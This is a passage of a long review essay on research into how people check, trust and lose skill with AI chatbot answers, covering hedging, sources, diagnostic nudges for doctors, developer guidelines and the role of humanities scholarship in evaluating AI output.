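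By week four, participants' accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, almost entirely because they recognised fewer fakes. They judged these items right after using the chatbot, in the first session as well as the last, so the drop isn't measured from their accuracy before they had ever used it. Yet when the figure made headlines, 24 Канал, a Ukrainian outlet that relayed The Guardian's report, presented it as a fall from participants' initial results.

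A better measure of lasting ability is how people did at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot. That score fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7), which could be due to chance. Tiredness or boredom late in a 40-minute session could explain part of the larger fall. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so it is unclear whether such a group would also have declined. The results give little reason to think that the chatbot taught people to spot fakes, but they don't establish that it damaged their ability.

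Randomised trials deal with this problem by comparing AI users with people who never had AI. Liu and Christian's team ran three, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people practised fractions with or without GPT-5, which could give them the answers. They then tried three more problems without help. Those who had used AI got 57% right, and the others got 74%.

Much of this gap may have come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could solve three with GPT-5's help. In the second trial, they screened people with a test before anyone used AI, and the gap shrank to six points (71% for people who had used AI, 77% for those who hadn't). People who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% right, while those who asked for hints or explanations got 76%, about the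 same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use AI, so asking for hints may not explain the higher scores.

The practice sessions lasted only about fifteen minutes, hardly long enough to lose a skill. More probably, people without AI got more practice, and people with it got used to quick answers and tried less hard when the answers stopped. That matters to a school, but it is a different problem from losing an existing skill, as when an accountant can no longer read a balance sheet.

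*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined a skill that people need to check AI output. It gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 points, but it is large by either measure.

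The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing prompts.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by six patterns of use. People who had the assistant write or repair their code without trying to understand it averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts, or had the assistant explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86%. However, each group had only two to seven members, and curious programmers may ask better questions and also learn more. The quiz came right after the tasks and tested whether people had learned something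 new, not whether they had lost something they knew.

Two other studies suggest the same. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. They asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and inferred AI use from how they practised. Users whose practice showed more signs of AI improved more slowly, except those on teams at elite contests. AI may have slowed the others down, or people who were already improving slowly may have turned to AI.

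### Thinking less on a task and losing a skill

Surveys can reach people in real jobs, but they rely on self-reports. In 2025, Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft collected more than 900 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers, including social workers and programmers, and asked how much critical thinking each task had involved. Al-Sibai (2025), in *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, reports that people who trusted the AI's accuracy more said they thought less critically.

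The headline overstates the survey, which didn't measure skill or changes in skill. A person might reasonably trust a model to reformat a list of addresses and give the task little thought. Lee and his co-authors do warn that handing over routine work deprives people of practice and leaves them "atrophied and unprepared" for the exceptions. The coding trial makes that prediction reasonable, but a survey at a single point in time can't test it.

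*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled studies can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what those people could do without AI. The paper does not treat current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

Detecting lasting loss would require a longer experiment with people who already have the skill. Researchers could randomly assign experienced editors to work with or without AI for six months. At the start and the end, both groups would check texts of equal difficulty without AI, and not right after using it. The researchers would count how many planted errors the editors caught and how many correct statements they wrongly changed. If the AI group had fallen behind, everyone would work without AI for a few months and take the test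 again. A gap that remained would be evidence of lasting loss rather than a lack of recent practice.

Trainees can't lose a skill they never acquired, so researchers would have to compare them instead with trainees who learned the same work without AI. That will become difficult once every newsroom and hospital trains people with it.

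## What makes people check more

People who could catch an error still have to look for it, and many proposals aim to make them look. But a proposal can seem to work when it has only made people suspicious, because someone who rejects every answer accepts no wrong ones but also loses all the right ones. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, rewards and instant feedback led people to reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. Few people earn money for each correct answer in ordinary life, though, so most proposals change what the chatbot displays or when.

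Most people say they already check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. Asked why they checked, 58.5% said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing it on, and 38.9% checked when the subject was important. Most often they looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources, and they rarely asked the chatbot how confident it was. These are self-reports, and people seem to overstate how often they open sources.

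### Expressing doubt

The simplest proposal is to put a warning in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer unaided. Everyone could search the web. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers with links from what the researchers called an AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. In one of these three groups, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

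The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI. The figures for people without AI show how often they reached the AI's answer on their own.

| Group | Same answer when the AI was right | Same answer when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |
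| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |

People who saw first-person hedges accepted fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. They answered 72.8% of all questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

The hedges probably helped by making people look for information elsewhere. In the group with first-person hedges, people said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The hedges can't have helped by pointing to the errors, because the researchers had placed them at random and a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should work better.

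Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group gives a less favourable result. An impersonal hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 points, but it also reduced acceptance of right ones by almost 12, so the effect was mostly a general loss of trust. A first-person hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points and of right ones by 3 or 4. People in the first-person group were also more careful with unhedged answers than people who never saw a hedge, so an occasional warning may make people more careful throughout.

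Even when the AI used first-person hedges, people did worse on questions it got wrong than people who had no AI. If everyone's behaviour stayed the same, an AI without hedges would have to be right about 75% of the time for people to do as well with it as without it, compared with 58% for an AI with first-person hedges. A more accurate system would presumably hedge less often, which might change how people respond.

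First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges, and one participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". A company competing for users therefore has a reason to leave out the wording that worked best.

Small changes in the wording of an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% that began "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". Every figure in the paper's table is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so a gap of a few points means little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is 32 points, even though the two phrases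 mean nearly the same thing to most speakers.

People disagree about what a confidence percentage means, even though it looks precise. Warren and her co-authors interviewed eight AI users about designs that displayed a confidence level under each answer. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to check it herself.

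Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, with or without a confidence level or sources. These additions slightly changed people's opinions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted differently. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

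### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Models assign probabilities to their answers, and a developer could use these to decide which answers need a hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information normally reaches the user. In experiments with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

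In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people gave the right answer the higher estimate only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, so the models' explanations conveyed very little of the information in those probabilities.

In a second set of experiments, participants saw a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one, or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence estimates favoured the right answer over a wrong one in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with none. A user who asks for more detail may therefore become more convinced for no good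 reason.

The researchers had also varied how sure each explanation sounded. To simulate a chatbot whose wording matched the model's probability, they kept only the estimates for which the two matched, such as those for an "I am not sure" version of an answer with a low probability. These estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better. However, nobody in the experiment used such a chatbot. Matching would also make people's estimates worse whenever a model assigned a high probability to a wrong answer, because the explanation would then sound sure.

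Matching the wording to the model's probability improved people's estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects, which ranged up to professional level. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases.

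The contrast with Kim's experiment probably arises because Kim's participants could search the web, whereas Steyvers's had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful to people who can then look the answer up, ask an expert or decline to answer, but it doesn't help people without those options find a better answer.

### Explanations for radiologists

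Specialists have more knowledge to test an explanation against. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output that gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

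For the list, the table counts only the top diagnosis. It shows ranges because the researchers reported cases with sound and faulty explanations separately.

| Format | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
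| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The paper attributes it to doctors' greater ability to spot and correct the model's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, so that comparison doesn't support this explanation. They did follow more of the right diagnoses, and the model was also right on 16 cases instead of 15 when it wrote out its reasoning.

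Spitzer and colleagues found that the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after they adjusted statistically for whether the model was right. But it disappeared when they looked only at cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists got 94% of those cases right with the reasoning and 96% with the list. This comparison is inconclusive because it leaves out the cases on which the formats differed most. The 30% figure for wrong diagnoses is also inconclusive because it rests on only four cases.

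The poor result for lists is more surprising, because doctors routinely write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. Spitzer and his co-authors suggest that a list of five looks complete, so the reader stops thinking about what might be missing. In three of the seven cases where the top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, but the longer list did not make doctors more critical of its first item.

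### Do people open the sources?

A link gives the reader something outside the answer to compare it with, which an explanation does not. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, and that clickable sources made them rely more on right ones. This is better than making people suspicious of every answer, but it depends partly on whether they open the links.

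In Kim's experiment, people clicked at least one link for between 31% and 35% of the answers, depending on the group, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers. Some may have exaggerated, and others may have counted reading the list of links, like the participant who assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. Kim and colleagues note that surveys and click records can give very different impressions of how much people check, which is a good reason to be cautious about the claims in Warren's survey.

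Clicks are much rarer in ordinary searches. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. These figures don't show that people accepted wrong answers when they didn't click. Many searches are trivial, and searches that produce a summary may be easier to answer without opening a website. But people can't catch many errors through links they almost never open, and those links may still make the summary look reliable.

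Several people Warren and her co-authors interviewed said that sources were valuable but took effort to check, and one admitted that she probably wouldn't bother if she were in a hurry. They preferred designs that showed the relevant excerpt next to the claim. An excerpt makes it easier to see whether a source supports a sentence, but it doesn't show what the answer left out. Some had also followed links to websites that did not exist, which should at least make readers suspicious, but only those who click the links.

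### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make it harder to accept an AI's answer without checking it. Ibrahim and colleagues list extra clicks and disclaimers as possible measures. Showing the word "Verify" on the screen did not help Skitka's students, so a reminder that people can ignore may be too weak. A stronger version requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. If the two answers differ, they have a specific disagreement to resolve, whereas someone who sees the AI's answer first may never think of another.

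The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), which predates today's chatbots. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Taken together, these three delays reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

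The better the designs worked, the less people liked them. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, wrong AI answers misled such people less to begin with, so the designs may do least for the users who need them most.

Deciding first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. Doctors in the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues had to decide first, and they corrected fewer than half of their errors when GPT-5 was right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. This evidence suggests that people who have already decided are harder to influence, whether the advice is good or bad.

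Whether it helps to decide before seeing a model's advice depends on how good the advice is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor and a model disagree on 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. If she sees the model's answer first, she follows 90% of its right suggestions and 60% of its wrong ones. If she decides first, she follows 80% and 40%. When the model is right in 50 of the 100 cases, deciding first loses her five correct diagnoses and gains her ten. When it is right in 80, she loses eight and gains four. At these rates, deciding first helps only if the model is wrong in more than a third of their disagreements. Deciding first could therefore help with a weak model and do harm with a strong one, even though it makes her better at telling good advice from bad in both cases.

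### A traffic light for doctors

It might be better to slow people down only when an answer looks doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 doctors trained to use AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

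The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, both based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

Doctors who had these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. In the same team's 2025 trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 11.6 points compared with unaltered advice. If errors lowered scores as much in the new trial, the aids made up for about two-thirds of the loss, though this comparison is rough because the two trials used different models.

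The published result combines all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more wrong advice. If the whole improvement came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. But part of it may have come from a green light encouraging doctors to accept sound advice they would otherwise have ignored. Or the aids may have made doctors too suspicious of sound advice, in which case the improvement on the flawed cases was even larger. Separate scores for the flawed and sound cases would show which happened.

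The trial also tested two aids together: a figure for ChatGPT's average accuracy and a light that indicates which cases to doubt. The figure might help someone like Doctor A in the earlier example, but Doctor B would need the light. The light therefore seems more promising, but only a trial that tested each aid separately could confirm this.

It is also unclear how much checking the doctors did themselves. A doctor who saw a red light might have gone back to the patient's symptoms and worked out what was wrong, or she might just have trusted three models over one. Either could raise her score, but the second would mean that much of the checking was automatic, which matters for premise 5. The planted errors may have made the automatic check look better than it is, because the researchers wrote them into ChatGPT's advice and the other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes.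 When ChatGPT makes its own mistakes, models trained on similar text may make them too and give its advice a green light.

### What developers say they want

Some of these measures could be built into the models themselves, and two of the largest developers have published guidance on how their models should treat users' reliance. These documents are voluntary, unlike the legal duties of oversight that apply to some AI systems.

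Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be calibrated and open about how confident it is. It says people can appropriately depend on sources they can't check themselves, such as a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, but only if the source is reliable and their trust would change if it weren't. It also says that Claude should not encourage reliance that is against a person's real interests, judged by whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can just write it.

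Trust that responds to reliability is close to the idea of appropriate reliance. It is more demanding than a rule to add warnings because it requires users to notice when the model is less reliable than usual. People in Steyvers's experiments could barely do this from the models' ordinary explanations.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In Kim's experiment, when the AI was wrong, people without access to it did better than people who saw its hedged answers, which supports ranking no answer above a hedged wrong one. A later version advises models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance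 on the model.

These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, but the models may not do it. Ibrahim and her co-authors, one of whom works at OpenAI, write that current models often default to confident language and can't express uncertainty reliably. A newer model is not always more cautious, as Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 showed.

Even a model that followed its guidance perfectly might not change what users do. A developer could test this by planting errors in a model's answers, as Qazi and colleagues did, and publishing how often users accept the right and the wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar measure that compares how often people rely on a model's answers with how often those answers are correct. They suggest evaluating advice about a career or a relationship, where nobody can mark an answer right or wrong, by asking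 weeks later whether the person achieved what they wanted.

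## Why humanities and social science scholarship is said to be needed

Hedges, links and warning lights can prompt a user to check an answer, but they don't give her the knowledge to judge it. Premise 4 is that for some outputs this knowledge belongs to the humanities and social sciences. Its defenders rarely set out their argument in steps. Pieced together from their papers, it goes roughly like this:

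1. Much AI output concerns people, the past, language and values.
2. The quality of such output often doesn't come down to one fact that a reader could look up.
3. Judging it takes knowledge of sources, context and live disputes.
4. The humanities and social sciences teach that knowledge.
5. So people need scholars from those fields to assess AI output.

The earlier steps do not fully support the conclusion. If history courses teach the right knowledge, a journalist with a history degree may know enough without consulting a professor. "Assess" is also vague. It could mean correcting a single answer, designing the tests that developers run on a model, or teaching other people to judge answers for themselves. A good argument for having scholars do one of these jobs may not apply to the others.

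### Answers with no single fact to look up

The fullest case for the first two steps comes from *Doing AI Differently* (Hemment, Kommers and colleagues, 2025), the white paper of a programme at the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It says that AI has taken a "qualitative turn". Older systems mostly produced numbers or worked within narrow domains, whereas language models produce text that has more in common with the documents humanists study than with equations. The paper therefore calls for people to examine this text with humanist methods such as close reading.

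They distinguish this from making AI "interpretable", which means finding out how a system arrives at its output. Suppose a model describes the Indian uprising of 1857 as a mutiny. An engineer might trace which parts of the model produced the word. A historian could explain that "mutiny" was the British name for the uprising, and that many Indians call it the First War of Independence.

In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) develop the idea using hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. They argue that cultural output has three features that ordinary tests handle badly. Its meaning depends on context (situatedness), several readings of it can be valid at once (plurality), and those readings can conflict in ways no one can resolve (ambiguity). Software that works out whether "light" means "not heavy" or "not dark" is right to remove an ambiguity, but removing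 all the ambiguities from a poem would make it worse.

Many uses of AI have checkable answers that need no scholarly interpretation, such as whether the travel agency's customers need a visa. Kommers and his co-authors accept that standard tests work for well-defined tasks, and they limit their claim to other tasks. But they also compare sorting a model's outputs into right and wrong with asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*, which goes too far. ChatGPT's invented title for Adam Kalai's thesis was simply wrong, and even an answer about 1857 contains dates and names that anyone can look up. Usually only part of an answer needs interpretation, such as its choice of words, its emphasis and its account of why something happened.

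### Did Nero burn Rome?

Source criticism, the historian's method of asking who made a document, when, for whom, and what supports it, shows what judging that part involves. Suppose a student asks a model about the great fire of Rome and gets this answer, made up for the example:

> In July AD 64, a fire destroyed much of Rome. The emperor Nero had ordered it to clear land for a new palace, and he sang about the fall of Troy while the city burned. Three ancient historians, Tacitus, Suetonius and Cassius Dio, confirm this. Nero then blamed the Christians and had many of them killed.

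The three historians are real, and all of them wrote about the fire. A check that the sources exist would find nothing wrong.

A historian would start with who these men were and when they wrote. Tacitus was about eight when the fire happened and wrote some fifty years later. Suetonius was born after the fire, and Dio wrote roughly 150 years after it.

Next she would ask whom they wrote for. Tacitus and Dio were both senators writing for the Roman elite, and Nero had put senators to death. The dynasty that took power after the civil war following his death also had good reason to encourage stories about his crimes. This explains why people would have repeated the stories without much evidence, though the stories could still be true.

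Then she would read the sources. Tacitus writes that nobody could be sure whether the fire was an accident or Nero's doing, because earlier authors had given both versions. He places Nero in a coastal town when it began, describes the shelter and cheap grain Nero provided for the victims, and mentions the singing only as a rumour. Suetonius and Dio, however, accuse Nero outright.

Historians think Tacitus, Suetonius and Dio drew on some of the same earlier histories, which are now lost, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of three separate witnesses. They also disagree about where Nero sang. Tacitus places him on a private stage, Suetonius in a tower and Dio on the palace roof.

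The motive is an inference from what happened later. Nero did build a new palace on burnt land, but people can profit from a fire they didn't start, and this one also destroyed the palace he already had. Only Tacitus connects the punishment of the Christians with the fire. In 2015 the historian Brent Shaw argued that this persecution never took place, and other scholars have since defended Tacitus. The student would not learn about either dispute from the answer.

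Most of this does not require a historian's training. Anyone can find the relevant page in a translation of Tacitus in ten minutes. The lost histories and the argument about the Christians take longer, but a good introduction to the period covers them. Scholars have already done and published the work on an event this famous. The student mainly lacks the habit of asking these questions, and she could learn that without becoming a historian.

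### What models have and haven't read

A sceptic could go further and ask why anyone needs a person who has read Tacitus and the modern writing about him, since the training text of a large model surely includes Tacitus and much of that writing. If the student had asked a current model how strong the evidence against Nero was, the answer would probably have included most of what the historian told her.

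*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2026), by eight American humanities and computing researchers, makes eight claims: models make words, but people make meaning; AI requires a broader understanding of culture; AI can never be representative; bigger models are not always better; training data is not all equivalent; openness is not an easy fix; limited access to computing power lets companies capture research; and treating AI as universal gives a narrow picture of human beings. Several concern who builds and controls AI, but those about meaning, representativeness and training data matter most for assessing AI outputs.

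The claim about representativeness is the most direct answer to the sceptic. Historians work with archives that have gaps, which they call silences, and some are permanent. Enslaved people, for example, mostly appear in records that other people made for their own purposes. Klein and colleagues describe how historians of slavery have learned to work with such records. Jessica Marie Johnson, a co-author, borrows the "null value", which marks a missing entry in a database, to hold a place for people whose stories nobody can recover.

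A plantation ledger might be the only record of a woman, and give just her name, age and price. A model asked for her biography could write a moving one, with details that are typical of the period and that no source contradicts. A historian of slavery would know that no record could have supplied those details. Kalai's result on facts that appear only once suggests that models are most likely to invent things where the written record is this thin.

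Another part of the claim about training data is that developers rarely disclose what their data contains or why they chose it. A reader often can't tell whether a model's sentence about 1857 comes from a colonial schoolbook or recent research. Source criticism begins with who made a document and when, which she can't determine from a model's answer without citations.

Readers expect to find intention and care behind prose, and Klein and her co-authors argue that this expectation creates the illusion that a model "knows" something. This plausibly explains why fluent answers are persuasive, and it fits Steyvers's finding that longer explanations made people more confident. But it is an interpretation drawn from literary theory, and Steyvers's experiments didn't test it against simpler explanations, such as that people take length as a sign of effort.

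The reply is therefore much more convincing for the ledger than for Nero. Specialists are hard to replace when the evidence is undigitised, sparse or missing. When the scholarship is plentiful and online, the model can draw on it, though someone still has to notice when an answer hasn't used it. Whether another model could notice this is a question for premise 5.

### Illusions of understanding

Anthropologist Lisa Messeri and psychologist M. J. Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that even a flawless AI answer can leave scientists less well informed than they believe. They found four visions of AI in recent proposals for its use in research: an Oracle that digests the literature, a Surrogate that stands in for human participants or other sources of data, a Quant that processes datasets too large for people to analyse, and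 an Arbiter that judges papers. In all four, AI is expected to overcome human limits, so scientists may come to trust these tools as colleagues.

Messeri and Crockett expect this trust to produce three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, a person thinks she understands something better than she does. For example, an economist whose software predicts very accurately which tenants will fall behind on rent might think she knows why they do. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers across a field mostly ask the questions they can answer with AI tools and come to believe there are no others. In the illusion of objectivity, people assume that a tool has no point of view, or that it can represent every point of view, when it reflects those of its developers and its training data.

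Good evidence for the first of these comes from outside AI. In experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. People who search the internet for explanations also overestimate what they know. The illusion of breadth is more of a forecast, but it has a precedent. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers used questionnaires more and measured behaviour less, because questionnaires are easier to run online.

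They argue that more sophisticated models and fewer hallucinations won't remove these illusions. This seems right for explanatory depth, because a reader can have a correct answer without understanding it well enough to explain it. A better model may make that gap harder to notice. So catching errors, which is all that premise 3 covers, is only part of critical assessment.

The case for including humanities scholars in particular is less clear. Messeri and Crockett recommend teams whose members differ in training and background, and they cite evidence that interdisciplinary teams do more trustworthy AI research in biology and medicine. But a team of a doctor and a statistician would also be interdisciplinary. An anthropologist may be better than either at noticing whose point of view a tool has left out, but that is a separate claim. Messeri and Crockett also think the risk may be low when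 people use AI for work they could do themselves, although a field full of such users could still ask too narrow a range of questions.

### Whose expertise?

One objection to step 4 is that experts in any field learn to weigh evidence. A careful chemist also asks where a claim came from and whether two results are independent. Klein and her co-authors reject the idea that humanistic thinking is just a style anyone can adopt, and give the example of *Constab Ballads*, a 1912 book by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay. To analyse it, a scholar has to read McKay's version of a historical Jamaican dialect, know Caribbean history and American literature, and understand how the printed book and its online edition came to look as they do. A chemist could check a model's summary of the book for contradictions, but she couldn't tell whether the model had misread the dialect.

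This answers the chemist well, but it also distinguishes between humanities scholars by specialty. Someone who has spent ten years on McKay is hardly better placed than the chemist to judge an answer about Nero. The humanities cover many separate bodies of knowledge, so the argument supports asking the right specialist much more than it supports putting a humanities scholar on every committee.

Universities don't have all of the relevant knowledge either. In *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) discuss how to find text that demeans a social group. Sociolinguists are good at identifying patterns of language, but members of the group know things from experience that a sociolinguist may miss. For example, disabled people might point out that calling them "inspirational" can be demeaning.

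Scholars also disagree among themselves, which raises the question of whose judgement should count. *The case for humanities-based studies of AI production and effects* (2026), a review of humanities writing on AI, finds deep-seated opposing positions across the disciplines. Klein and her co-authors, for example, complain that AI researchers listen too much to analytic philosophers, whose taste for general claims suits engineers looking for a quick fix. Kommers and colleagues reply that conflict is normal, because different communities interpret things within different frameworks, and that a good test should allow for this.

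Scholars who disagree about what happened can still agree about what is wrong with an AI's answer. A historian who believes that Nero started the Great Fire of Rome and one who doesn't would both strike out a sentence saying that Tacitus confirms it, and would want a student to know that the question is open. Their disagreement may be unhelpful to a developer who has to decide whether to release a model, because it makes it hard to score an answer for reaching the right verdict on Nero, but they can still mark the answer down for misreporting a source or hiding a dispute.

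### Checking single answers

There will never be enough scholars to check AI outputs one at a time. A historian who spent ten minutes on each answer would get through 48 in an eight-hour day. That is enough for a museum using a model to draft its wall labels, but far too few to help the millions of people who ask chatbots about history at home. Checking individual outputs makes sense where many people will rely on one text, or where an error would do serious harm, as in a report on a country's conditions that a court will use to decide an asylum claim. In other cases, scholars can help only indirectly.

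### Designing the tests

Scholars in these fields can contribute indirectly by helping to design the evaluations that developers use to compare models and decide what to fix. A good test can lead to better answers overall, though it can't show whether any particular answer is correct. Wallach and her co-authors argue that designing such tests is a measurement problem familiar to social scientists. Political scientists have spent decades measuring concepts such as ideology and democracy, which can't be observed directly and have disputed definitions. AI evaluations face much the same problem when they measure stereotyping or reasoning ability.

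Their main concern is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark from 2020, shows how a test can fail to do this. It consists of pairs of almost identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so an unbiased model should score about 50%.

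Wallach and colleagues object that the benchmark defines a stereotype only in general terms. Its designers relied on crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, who had to use their own ideas of what a stereotype is. These workers might disagree, for instance, about whether a true generalisation can count as a stereotype.

For example, suppose that 20 of 100 pairs are like "Women earn less than men on average" and the same sentence with the sexes swapped. The first version is true in most countries. A model prefers the true version in all 20 pairs and the stereotype in 40 of the other 80, so it scores 60% and looks biased. Without the 20 disputed pairs, it scores 40 out of 80, or 50%, and looks fair. Adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which score is right. Someone has to decide what "stereotype" should cover, and give reasons.

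Wallach and her co-authors propose making that decision openly, before building the test. To measure demeaning text, for example, researchers would first choose which social groups to consider and explicitly define the term. They would then draw on social psychology and sociolinguistics to list observable signs of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, before writing instructions for the people or software that count these signs. People who can't read code could join the argument about the definition and point out, say, that the list leaves out slurs.

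Researchers would then look for evidence that the test works. If its scores hardly differed from those of a test for hostile language in general, it might be detecting only hostility. Mathematics benchmarks have failed a check of this kind, because some scores vary with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

In the paper's most interesting passage for premise 4, Wallach and her co-authors reply to a colleague who has no time to talk to social scientists. They say she can use their method without doing so, although consulting social scientists is probably a good idea when the stakes are high. On this view, AI developers need the methods of social science but don't always need to consult social scientists.

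Kommers and his co-authors propose tests that run over several exchanges instead of a single prompt, include people as well as models, and take account of the cultural setting in which people will use the system. The Oxford medical trial clearly supports including people, because the models did much better alone than when members of the public used them. A test of the models alone would have missed this difference, although finding it did not require hermeneutic methods.

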